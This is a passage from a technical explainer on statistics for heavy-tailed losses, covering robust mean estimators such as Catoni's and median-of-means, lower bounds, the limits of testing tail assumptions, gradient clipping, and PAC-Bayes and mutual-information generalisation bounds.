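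ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

ψ(x) is almost equal to x near zero and grows only logarithmically far from zero. With 1,000 losses and δ = 10⁻⁶, a loss one standard deviation above y counts as almost one standard deviation, a loss ten above counts as 8.4, and a loss a thousand above counts as 57.

The logarithm makes the Chernoff step work without an MGF for the losses. The exponential of ψ(x) is at most 1 + x + x²/2 for every x, so

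E[exp(ψ(a(X − y)))] ≤ 1 + a(μ − y) + a²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2.

The right-hand side contains only the mean and the variance. The rest of the proof applies Markov's inequality at two values of y, one on each side of μ, and shows that the solution lies between them with high probability. With the best a, the error bar is

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/(n − 2 ln(2/δ))), provided that n > 2 ln(2/δ).

For 1,000 losses, this error bar is 3.3 standard errors at δ = 0.01 and 5.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The constant 2 under the root is the best possible, because finite-variance losses include normal losses, and no estimator can beat the average on those. The best a depends on σ. An upper limit on σ also works, but it makes the bar proportionally wider.

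The trimmed mean is the oldest of the alternatives. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that uses half the losses to set a lower and an upper cutoff, moves any loss in the other half that falls outside the cutoffs to the nearer one, and averages that half. In their proof, they set the share of losses beyond each cutoff in proportion to ln(8/δ)/n. The trimmed mean doesn't require knowing σ and tolerates some deliberately corrupted data. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) describes recent extensions to corrupted data and infinite variance.

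*Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R* (Lee and Valiant, 2020) obtains the best constant without knowing σ. The estimator starts from a rough median-of-means estimate c. It then discards a fraction of each loss proportional to (Xᵢ − c)², capped at 1, with the fractions scaled to sum to ln(1/δ)/3. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this removes the equivalent of 4.6 losses regardless of sample size. Before averaging, the estimator replaces the discarded fraction of each loss with the same fraction of c.

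The number ln(1/δ)/3 comes from the right skew of a Poisson count of rare failures. If the count has mean m, the values whose probability is at least δ are centred on about m + ln(1/δ)/3, so an estimate with symmetric error bars should subtract ln(1/δ)/3 from the count. The error bar is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) · σ times a factor that approaches 1 as both δ and ln(1/δ)/n go to zero. van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, point out that this is a limiting result, while Catoni's error bar is explicit at every n for which it exists.

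| Method | Standard errors at δ = 0.01 | Standard errors at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Needed to compute the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average, any finite variance | 10 | 1,000 | nothing |
| Trimmed mean, Lugosi and Mendelson's version | 33 | 51 | δ |
| Median-of-means | 12 | 21 | δ |
| Catoni, n = 1,000 | 3.3 | 5.5 | δ and σ |
| Lee and Valiant, leading term only | 3.0 | 5.3 | δ |
| Sample average, exactly normal losses | 2.6 | 4.9 | nothing |

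These are guaranteed bars, and the large constants for the trimmed mean and median-of-means come partly from simple proofs.

For small samples, van Parys and Zwart sharpen the result. When σ is known, they construct an estimator, tuned to a chosen margin t, that exceeds μ by more than t with probability at most (1 + t²/σ²)^(−n/2). The same bound holds for falling below μ by more than t. For 20 losses with standard deviation 1 and a one-sided δ of 10⁻⁶, the margin is 1.73. The textbook sub-exponential margin for the average of 20 exponential losses was 2.76, so in this case an estimator that assumes only a known variance has a better guarantee than the sample average has under a light-tail assumption.

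### Two distributions that no estimator can tell apart

Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) use a pair of distributions in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* to show a limit on how accurate any mean estimator can be. Under the first, a loss is c with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean is pc. The second replaces c with −c, so the mean is −pc.

With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, a sample from either distribution contains only zeros. The estimator must then return the same number in both cases, and that number is at least pc away from one of the two means. So for one of the distributions, the estimator errs by pc or more with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ/2. Choosing p so that this equals δ gives p of about ln(1/(2δ))/n. The variance is c²p(1 − p), so the error pc is at least σ√p, or about

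σ√(ln(1/(2δ))/n).

The estimators above achieve this bound up to a constant. The argument applies to any estimator computed from the sample, because the sample lacks the only evidence that distinguishes the two distributions.

The same pair shows what happens when the variance is infinite. Suppose that only E|X − μ|^(1+α) is finite, for some α between 0 and 1, and equals M. (This α is not the exponent of a power-law tail.) For small p, M is about c^(1+α)p, so c can be as large as (M/p)^(1/(1+α)), and the unavoidable error pc becomes

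M^(1/(1+α)) · (ln(1/(2δ))/n)^(α/(1+α)).

The rate drops from n^(−1/2) to n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error bar takes eight times as many losses rather than the usual four. Median-of-means achieves this rate without knowing α or M. The sample average also has a typical error of this order, so when the variance is infinite, the better estimators mainly slow the growth of the error bar as δ shrinks.

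Devroye and colleagues show that no estimator has a sub-Gaussian error bar when δ is much smaller than e^(−n), even for light-tailed Laplace losses. Degenne and Mathieu (2024), in *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation*, find that for such small δ the error bar must grow exponentially in ln(1/δ)/n if the tester assumes only that the variance is finite.

### Choosing δ in advance

Every method in the table that guarantees a sub-Gaussian error bar for all finite-variance losses takes the failure probability δ as an input. A tester who wants error bars at failure probabilities of 1% and one in a million therefore gets two different estimates of the mean from the same data. Devroye and colleagues prove that this dependence on δ is unavoidable, and Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified version of the argument with Poisson losses.

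Compare Poisson losses with mean 1/n, whose expected total over the sample is 1, with Poisson losses with mean c/n, whose expected total is c. An estimator that is accurate for the second distribution at moderate δ must often return a value close to c/n when the total is c. It returns such values equally often under the first distribution when the total is c, because the n losses have the same joint distribution in both cases once the total is fixed. Under the first distribution, the total is c with probability 1/(e · c!), and an estimate near c/n is then too high by about (c − 1)/n. A sub-Gaussian guarantee requires the probability of an error that large to shrink like exp(−c²), up to constants in the exponent. Since 1/c! shrinks much more slowly, the guarantee fails once c is large.

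With more information, a single estimator can work for many values of δ. If the tester knows the variance to within a constant factor, Devroye and colleagues give an estimator that works for all δ down to about e^(−n/2). If the third moment is finite, median-of-means with a number of blocks proportional to √n works for all δ down to about e^(−√n), up to constants in the exponent.

### No test can certify the tail

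The median-of-means estimate can be computed without σ, but its error bar depends on σ. With normal losses, the sample standard deviation can replace σ. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) note in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* that no such replacement works for all finite-variance distributions. For any rule that turns a sample into an interval of finite length, some finite-variance distributions make the interval miss the true mean with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The result goes back to Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*.

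The reason is again that a sample can miss a rare value. Suppose we take any distribution and, with a tiny probability τ, replace the loss by a huge number v. With probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, a sample from the new distribution contains no v and looks exactly like a sample from the old one, so the tester reports the same interval. But we can choose v to put the new mean anywhere. With 1,000 losses and τ = 10⁻⁶, v is absent from 99.9% of samples, and v = 10⁹ raises the mean by about 1,000.

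Losses are usually nonnegative, which makes a lower confidence bound on their mean possible, since a sample full of large losses is strong evidence that the mean is large. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, explains that there is no useful upper confidence bound on the mean of nonnegative variables without further restrictions. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests for a mean that assume only nonnegative data. Such tests can show that a system is worse than some standard, but not that it is better.

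The same mixture shows that no test can reliably verify a tail assumption from n samples. Suppose a test accepts a light-tailed distribution 90% of the time. Mixing in a power law with weight τ makes the distribution heavy-tailed, but the test still accepts it with probability at least 0.9 · (1 − τ)ⁿ, which approaches 90% as τ shrinks. A test that rarely accepts heavy-tailed distributions must therefore rarely accept light-tailed ones. No test can certify a heavy tail either, because cutting a power law at a high enough level makes it light-tailed but leaves almost every sample unchanged. *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution* (2012) proves a similar result for whether a variable takes only finitely many values, including for randomized tests.

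A sample can't confirm a light-tail assumption, though in practice it can refute one, as a badly bent Q–Q plot does for a normal distribution with a particular mean and variance. The tester therefore has to justify the assumption some other way, for example with a contract that caps losses. Several weaker assumptions are available. Catoni assumes a limit on the kurtosis, which lets the tester estimate the variance reliably. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes that the tails are approximately Pareto.

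Hammouda and colleagues express the assumption the tester has to make as an effective sample size. Let γ be the largest fraction such that losses within σ√(nγ/ln(1/δ)) of the mean account for at least a fraction γ of the variance. The effective sample size is nγ, and the best possible interval has length of order σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nγ)). The tester must assume a lower limit on γ, because they can't determine it from the sample.

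γ can change sharply as the number of runs grows. For the failure that produces a loss of a million once in 10,000 runs, at δ = 0.01, γ is 0.0001 until the test reaches about 46,000 runs and 1 beyond that. A test of 1,000 runs therefore has an effective sample size of 0.1.

In simulations on mixtures with a rare component, Hammouda and colleagues find that the Student t interval and an earlier interval by Devroye and colleagues miss the mean too often as γ falls from 1 to 0.1. The interval Hammouda and colleagues propose, built for a γ of 0.25, is wider and has its nominal coverage over this whole range.

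### Do these estimators ignore the losses that matter?

One objection to all these estimators is that they reduce the influence of the largest losses, which a safety tester cares about most. Hammouda and colleagues point out that rare observations that look like outliers may belong to the population, as catastrophic claims do for an insurer, and that removing them changes the quantity being estimated.

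Catoni answers that his method still estimates the mean of the full distribution, unlike traditional robust statistics, where the analyst suspects contamination and may settle for a different measure of the centre. His error bar covers the distance to that mean, including the bias from down-weighting. This is possible because the variance σ² is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, events with total probability p can shift the mean by at most σ√p. Losses so rare that a sample of n may well miss them have p of about ln(1/δ)/n, so they can shift the mean by at most about σ√(ln(1/δ)/n), the same form as the error bar.

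Down-weighting biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the estimator. For 1,000 Pareto losses with a mean of 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Catoni's estimator is centred on about 1.49. The trimmed mean described above, which moves the outer 17% of losses at each end to the cutoffs, is centred on about 1.35. Both biases are well within the guaranteed error bars, but a tester who reports the trimmed mean without its error bar understates the system's average loss by about 10%.

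The objection is strongest for the million-cost failure. In 100,000 runs, with about ten failures, the sample average is a reasonable estimate of the true mean of 100. Median-of-means at δ = 0.01 uses 37 blocks, and its estimate is 0 unless at least 19 of them contain a failure. The estimate is therefore 0 in more than 99% of tests. The guarantee still holds, because the error of 100 is within the error bar of 384, but the estimate ignores every failure in the sample. With ten failures in the sample, Catoni's estimator returns about 91 and Lee and Valiant's about 85.

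The reply is therefore right about the guarantee but doesn't justify every estimator in every case. Here the tester knows that a failure produces a loss of exactly a million. With that cap, Bernstein's inequality gives the plain average a one-sided error bar of about 110, so knowing the cap helps more than changing the estimator. When no cap is known, σ depends on losses that the sample may not contain. The tester should then report the assumed σ and the largest losses with any estimate, so that readers can see what the estimator has down-weighted.

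### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping applies the same idea to neural-network training. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over all the training data. Clipping replaces a gradient g that is longer than a threshold G with g · G/‖g‖, which has the same direction and length G. Like trimming, clipping introduces bias but limits the effect of any one extreme example.

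Studies disagree on whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban reported heavy tails in every setting they tried and argued that the noise makes training jump out of narrow minima of the loss towards wider ones. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019), the noise looked heavy-tailed for the language model BERT but well concentrated for the image classifier ResNet-50. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) consistently found light tails using four diagnostics, including Q–Q and Hill plots. It also distinguishes gradient noise from the distribution of the weights after long training, which can be heavy-tailed even when the noise is not.

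Recent measurements on language models mostly support heavy tails:

- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) finds them while training nanoGPT, a small language model, and reports that the noise grows in proportion to the gradient.
- *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimates tail indices separately for each weight matrix of a 287-million-parameter model, and also finds that the noise generally rises with the size of the gradient.
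- *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trains a 70-million-parameter model on 1.4 billion tokens and finds noise consistent with a tail index of about 1.5.

An index of 1.5 would mean infinite variance, and doubling the batch would then cut the typical noise by only about 21%, instead of 29%. But a training set is finite, so at any fixed setting of the weights the noise has a largest possible value and its variance is finite. A power law could still describe the noise over the range that training encounters, but tail estimators can make other distributions look like power laws, as the Hill estimator does with log-normal losses. There is good evidence that language-model gradients are far from normally distributed, but weaker evidence for any particular index.

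Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 shows that clipping can help, but not that it is always necessary. *Tight High-Probability Bounds for Nonconvex Heavy-Tailed Scenario Under Weaker Assumptions* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that clipped SGD converges with high probability under heavy-tailed noise, without assuming bounded gradients. *From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data* shows that plain SGD can perform worse as the dataset grows, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain extreme examples, and that clipping prevents this decline.

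*Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Liu, 2026) proves that classical methods such as online gradient descent achieve the best possible regret, the excess loss over the best fixed choice, without clipping and without knowing which moments are finite. The result assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region. This assumption partly replaces clipping, since even an enormous gradient cannot move the weights past the region's edge.

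Experiments also suggest that clipping can worsen results when tails are light. In the synthetic tests of *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), plain averaging of gradients works best when the researchers add no extra noise, while clipping and adaptive step sizes do better under heavy-tailed noise. *Open Problem* (2026) notes that AdamW, the standard optimizer for large language models, has a convergence guarantee for noise with finite variance, and lists the heavy-tailed case as unsolved.

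Clipping changes how training uses each batch but keeps the average training loss as the objective. In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi instead choose the model with the smallest Catoni estimate of its mean loss. They prove performance bounds for this method on losses whose tails are too heavy for the average to be reliable.

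## Bounds on the gap between training loss and true loss

The error bars so far apply to a system that the tester fixed before collecting the losses. Training violates this condition because a learning algorithm compares many candidate models by their average loss on n training examples and keeps one with a low average. That average is the model's training loss, and its expected loss on a fresh example is its true loss. The generalisation gap is the true loss minus the training loss. It is usually positive, because the chosen model's training loss may be low partly by chance.

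Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, explains that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen independently of the sample, but not to one selected for its low training loss on that sample. A valid bound therefore has to hold for every candidate at once. For M candidates with losses between 0 and 1, the union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true loss exceeds its training loss by more than √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), where n is the sample size.

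Suppose a million models guess independently at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so that every true error rate is 0.5. The lowest training error among them is typically about 0.42. At δ = 0.01, the error bar for a fixed model is 0.048, which gives an upper limit of 0.47, below the true error rate. Setting M to a million widens the error bar to 0.096 and raises the limit to 0.52, which is above the true rate.

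A neural network's weights can vary continuously, so M is infinite and the union bound gives no finite bound. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead replace ln M with a KL divergence, using an inequality that relates averages under two different distributions.

### The change-of-measure inequality

Let P and Q be two distributions of the same quantity. Their KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. For any function φ,

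E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ)].

This inequality bears the names of the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. To prove it, multiply each of P's probabilities by exp(φ) and rescale so that the total is 1. If P′ is the resulting distribution, then

KL(Q‖P′) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[φ] + ln E_P[exp(φ)],

and the left-hand side cannot be negative. It is zero when Q = P′, so no smaller right-hand side would be valid for every Q.

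Now take φ = λ(X − μ), where X is a loss and μ is its mean under P. Dividing by λ gives, for every λ above 0,

E_Q[X] − μ ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(λ(X − μ))])/λ.

The right-hand side is the Chernoff error bar for a single loss, with KL in place of ln(1/δ). The match has a simple explanation: conditioning P on an event of probability δ produces a distribution whose KL divergence from P is exactly ln(1/δ). Choosing the best λ therefore gives familiar formulas for how far a shift from P to Q can raise the mean loss:

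- for a sub-Gaussian loss, at most √(2σ²·KL);
- for a sub-exponential loss, at most √(2ν²·KL) while KL is below ν²/(2b²), and at most b·KL + ν²/(2b) beyond that;
- for a heavy-tailed loss, no limit, because the MGF is infinite for every positive λ.

| KL(Q‖P), in nats | Normal loss, variance 1 | Exponential loss, mean 1: bound with ν² = 2, b = 2 | Exponential loss: largest possible rise | Pareto loss, exponent 3 |
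|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.52 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | no limit |
| 10 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 12.6 | no limit |

The last column reflects a real possibility, not a weakness of the proof. For the Pareto loss with mean 1.5, let Q be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − w and from P conditioned on X > x with probability w. The KL divergence is at most w·ln(1/P(X > x)), or 3w ln x. If the divergence is limited to 0.1 nats and x = 1,000, w can be 0.0048, which raises the mean to 8.7. If x = 1,000,000, w can be 0.0024 and the mean is about 3,600. A KL penalty that keeps a language model close to a reference model can fail in the same way if the quantity it is meant to control is heavy-tailed.

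Other divergences can limit the shift for heavy-tailed losses. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, list an inequality for losses with a finite variance v:

|E_Q[X] − μ| ≤ √(v·χ²(Q‖P)),

where χ²(Q‖P) is the variance under P of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. The difficulty is the size of χ², which is always at least exp(KL) − 1. For the second mixture above, it is about 6 × 10¹².

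### PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a distribution over models instead of one model. The user fixes a prior π over the models before seeing the data, and training produces a posterior ρ, which may depend on the data in any way. Write L(f) for the true loss of a model f and L̂(f) for its training loss. With φ = λ(L − L̂), the change-of-measure inequality becomes

λ·E_ρ[L − L̂] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(λ(L − L̂))].

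The last expectation depends on the sample but not on ρ. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. If every model's loss is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ², that expected value is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λσ²/(2n).

If the prior is uniform over M models and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is ln M, the same term that appears in the union bound.

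With the best λ, the two added terms would sum to √(2σ²(KL + ln(1/δ))/n). But the best λ depends on the KL divergence, and therefore on the data, while the proof requires λ to be chosen before seeing the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that some earlier papers overlooked this. They divide the possible samples into n groups according to the KL divergence rounded up to a whole number, use the best λ for each group, and apply the union bound to the groups. This increases the bound only slightly, replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(en/δ). For a loss that is either 0 or 1, 50,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.10.

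The theorem also covers sub-exponential losses, for which the bound becomes linear in KL + ln(en/δ) once that quantity exceeds nν²/(2b²). For ν² = 2 and b = 2, this threshold is a quarter of a nat per training example.

Mutual-information bounds apply the same inequality to the model and the training sample together. Let Q be their joint distribution, and let P be the distribution in which the sample is independent of the model. KL(Q‖P) is then the mutual information I, which measures how much the trained model reveals about its own training sample. Under P the training loss is an ordinary average of n fresh losses, so its variance proxy is σ²/n, and the average gap is at most

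√(2σ²I/n).

Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation V_α*, credit this result to Xu and Raginsky. For sub-exponential losses, the bound is √(2ν²I/n) when I is below nν²/(2b²), and bI/n + ν²/(2b) otherwise. *How much does your data exploration overfit* (2015) applies the same argument to an analyst who computes many estimates and reports the most striking one. In that setting, I measures how much the choice of estimate depends on the noise in the data.

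A PAC-Bayes bound holds for the sample at hand with probability 1 − δ, while a mutual-information bound limits the gap averaged over samples. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues write the average of KL(ρ‖π) over samples as the mutual information I plus the KL divergence between the average posterior and the prior. Mutual information is therefore the smallest average KL divergence that any fixed prior can achieve. It grows with the number of parameters, which makes the bound useless for large networks. Later versions avoid this growth by pairing each training example with an unused one and measuring only how well one can tell from the model which of the two was in the training set.

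### The log loss

A model that gives probabilities to outcomes usually has as its loss −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This log loss has no upper limit, since p(y) can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the model chooses among K outcomes and its probabilities are correct. A loss of t or more requires an outcome with a probability of at most e^(−t). There are at most K such outcomes, so

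P(loss ≥ t) ≤ K·e^(−t).

This is an exponential tail, so the natural assumption is sub-exponential. The MGF shows why a sub-Gaussian assumption is too strong. At λ = 1, it is the sum of p(y) · 1/p(y) over the possible outcomes, which is at most K. For λ above 1, an outcome with probability q contributes q^(1−λ), which grows without limit as q shrinks. Each distribution over K outcomes has a bounded loss and therefore some variance proxy, but no one proxy works for all such distributions.

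If P is the model's distribution over K outcomes and Q is the true one, the change-of-measure inequality with λ = 1 bounds the mean log loss by ln K + KL(Q‖P). The exact value is the entropy of Q plus KL(Q‖P), so a uniform Q attains the bound. For a fixed Q, each extra nat of divergence adds a nat of loss, as in the linear regime of a sub-exponential loss with b = 1. A bound that grew like √KL would fail when the divergence is large enough.

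The tail bound depends on the model's probabilities being correct. If a model gives a probability of e^(−1000) to something that happens 1% of the time, 1% of its losses are 1,000 nats. Mixing the model's probabilities with a small share ε of the uniform distribution over the K possible outcomes caps the loss at ln(K/ε). With K = 50,000 and ε = 0.001, the cap is 17.7 nats, and the mixing adds at most about 0.001 nats to the loss on any outcome.

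### Sub-Gaussian against sub-gamma losses

The log loss also connects these bounds with Bayesian statistics. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) show in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that when λ = n, the posterior that minimizes the PAC-Bayes bound is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Choosing the model class with the smallest bound is then the same as choosing the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability the class gives to the training labels, averaged over its prior.

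They wanted to cover regression, where the log loss under normal noise is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error. For this they used the sub-gamma condition, which limits the logarithm of the MGF to

λ²s²/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/c.

Laurent and Massart's limit for squared normal errors has this form, with s² = 2 and c = 2. The sub-gamma condition describes the same kind of tail as the sub-exponential one, but its limit rises smoothly towards infinity, whereas the sub-exponential limit stops at a fixed λ. For sub-Gaussian losses, the resulting bound on the true loss is the training loss plus (KL + ln(1/δ))/n plus s²/2. For sub-gamma losses with c < 1, the last term becomes s²/(2(1 − c)).

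With λ = n, that last term does not shrink as n grows. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes this lack of convergence. Setting λ = √n gives a bound that converges for bounded losses, but its KL term shrinks more slowly.

Germain and colleagues compared the bounds on synthetic data with 20 input features, using 10 to a million training examples. The constants were s² = 0.28 and c = 0.005, so the permanent gap was 0.14. At every sample size, their bound was tighter than two bounds for bounded losses, which they computed on a version of the loss cropped to lie between 1 and 4. Of those two, the one that converges, with λ = √n, gave good guarantees only from about 100,000 examples.

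The gap of 0.14 is larger than the improvement from training. With these settings, a predictor drawn at random from the prior has an average true loss of 1.41, and training on unlimited data lowers this to 1.29. The bound tends to 1.43, so it never guarantees that the trained predictor is better than a random draw from the prior. This happens because the calculation of s² and c replaces exp(−λ · loss) with its largest possible value, 1, which leaves only the true loss averaged over the prior. The scale c therefore comes from the spread of the prior, not from the tails of the data.

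More seriously, the proof treats the n terms of the MGF as independent, although all n losses belong to the same predictor, drawn once from the prior. This step is valid if the sub-gamma condition holds for each predictor separately. In the experiment, the condition holds only on average over the prior, and the exact MGF term is infinite once n exceeds 200. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a single bound on the MGF that holds for every predictor.

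### Why only one tail matters

A guarantee that the true loss is not much higher than the training loss must rule out training averages that are too low. It therefore depends on the MGF of minus the loss, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note. For an exponential loss with mean 1, the logarithm of that MGF after centring is λ − ln(1 + λ), which is at most λ²/2 for every positive λ. The exponential loss therefore satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition in this direction with its true variance, and the linear regime never appears. The upper tail matters for guarantees that the true loss is not much lower than the training loss, or when Q makes large losses more common.

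The same is true of every nonnegative loss with a finite second moment, however heavy its upper tail. The proof starts from the inequality

e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for every u ≥ 0.

Set u = λX and take expected values. Since 1 + x is at most eˣ,

E[exp(−λX)] ≤ 1 − λμ + λ²E[X²]/2 ≤ exp(−λμ + λ²E[X²]/2).

Multiplying both sides by exp(λμ) gives the sub-Gaussian condition for μ − X with variance proxy E[X²], but only for positive λ. By the Chernoff step, the average then falls below μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2E[X²])), which is the one-sided bound from the section on squared errors.

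Very large losses do not weaken the bound on how far the average loss falls below the true loss, because exp(−λX) always lies between 0 and 1. For 1,000 Pareto losses with exponent 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error bar is 0.29 for an average below the true loss and about 1.0 for an average above it.

The inequality also fits into the PAC-Bayes theorem. If E[X²] is at most m for every model, the true loss exceeds the training loss, both averaged over the posterior, by at most

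√(2m(KL + ln(en/δ))/n).

This has the form of the sub-Gaussian bound, but the loss may have a power-law tail.

### Losses with infinite variance

Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assumes only that E[X^(1+ε)] is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. For an average of nonnegative losses, this assumption gives the one-sided bound from the section on power-law losses. Its proof is the one just given, with u^(1+ε)/(1+ε) in place of u²/2. Written as an error bar, with M for E[X^(1+ε)], the bound is

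M^(1/(1+ε)) · ((1+ε) ln(1/δ)/(εn))^(ε/(1+ε))

Aminian derives bounds for finite sets of models, PAC-Bayes bounds and information-theoretic bounds, all of which shrink like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), where n is the number of examples. With ε = 1, this is the usual 1/√n rate. With ε = 0.1, halving the bounds takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

Devroye and colleagues' pair of indistinguishable distributions shows that no estimator can achieve a better rate than this. For nonnegative losses, the training average therefore already gives an upper bound on the true loss with the best possible rate, and median-of-means could improve at most the constants. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian et al., 2025) obtains the same rate for a tilted average, which replaces the training average with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The advantage of the tilted average is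 that it can also limit the influence of corrupted training examples.

Eshima and colleagues extend the one-sided result to infinite families of models and to quantities that are not averages. They consider a function f of n independent inputs that has an upper limit in each input when the others are fixed. Let Dₖ be the distance from f to its limit in the k-th input. If the sum of the expected values of Dₖ^(1+ε) is at most V for every setting of the other inputs, then

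P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(ε/(1+ε)) · t^((1+ε)/ε) / V^(1/ε)).

Eshima and colleagues' proof shortens Maurer and Pontil's entropy method, which integrates the KL divergence of a reweighted distribution from the original. They instead use the KL divergence of the original from the reweighted distribution, which equals the logarithm of the centred MGF, so they don't need to integrate. They show that this divergence is at most the sum of its one-input versions.

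For learning, f is the largest generalisation gap in the family. A loss on one training example can only reduce the gaps, and it reduces the largest one by at most X/n, where X is the loss on that example of the model that would have the largest gap if the example's loss were zero. This makes V equal to M/n^ε, where M is now an upper bound on E[X^(1+ε)] for every model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every model in the family is at most Aminian's error bar above plus 2R. R is the Rademacher complexity, the average over random signs of the largest correlation between any model's losses and those signs, and it is larger for richer families.

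Aminian's bound for a finite set uses the union bound instead, so it grows with the number of models. Eshima and colleagues' version covers infinite families, but a finite moment does not guarantee that R is small or even finite. For a family of neural networks with heavy-tailed losses, bounding R may be the hardest part.

Some other bounds use different moments or a different measure of dependence:

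- Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, cut the loss at a threshold and treat the excess separately. Their PAC-Bayes bounds shrink like 1/√n when only the second moment is finite, and the rate approaches 1/n as higher moments become available.
- Holland, in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, assumes three bounded moments and replaces the training average with a robust estimate.
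- Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues bound the absolute size of the average gap, so they need no lower limit on the loss. The price is a stronger measure of how much the model depends on the sample, which can be infinite when the mutual information is finite.
- Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, in *Stability beyond Bounded Differences*, limit how much replacing one training example can change the result. Eshima and colleagues note that the resulting probabilities shrink only like a power of t when the variance is infinite.

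### The second moment has to come from somewhere

The one-sided bound holds for every tail, but its width depends on E[X²], which the tester must know or bound. Because E[X²] equals the variance plus μ², the error bar is a little too wide for light-tailed losses and very wide for rare, large ones. To be 99% sure that the average is at least half the true mean, the tester needs about 37 E[X²]/μ² independent losses. The ratio E[X²]/μ² is 1.33 for the Pareto loss with exponent 3, so 50 losses are enough. For the failure that produces a loss of a million once in 10,000 runs, the ratio is 10,000, so the tester needs about 370,000 runs.

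Estimating E[X²] from the sample introduces another unknown moment. The average of the squared losses is rarely far below E[X²], because squared losses are nonnegative, but the error bound for this estimate contains E[X⁴]. The error bound for an estimate of E[X⁴] contains E[X⁸], and so on, so at some point we need an assumption that does not come from the sample.

The simplest assumption is a cap on the loss. If each loss X lies between 0 and c, then E[X²] is at most cμ, where μ is the true loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss X̄ over n independent predictions then satisfies μ − X̄ ≤ √(2cμ ln(1/δ)/n), which can be solved for μ. For example, suppose the log loss is capped at 17.7 nats and averages 1 nat over 10,000 independent predictions. With δ = 0.01, the true loss is at most 1.14 nats, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.27 nats.

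If the losses have no known cap, the tester can instead assume a limit κ on the ratio E[X²]/μ². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is at most X̄/(1 − √(2κ ln(1/δ)/n)), if the square root is below 1. With 1,000 losses, κ = 1.33 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.12 times the average. The ratio has no units, so the same limit holds if the losses are rescaled. But when training has chosen the model, the limit must hold for every model that training could have chosen, including models that almost always do well but occasionally have very large losses.

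## Choosing actions with confidence bounds that assume sub-Gaussian rewards

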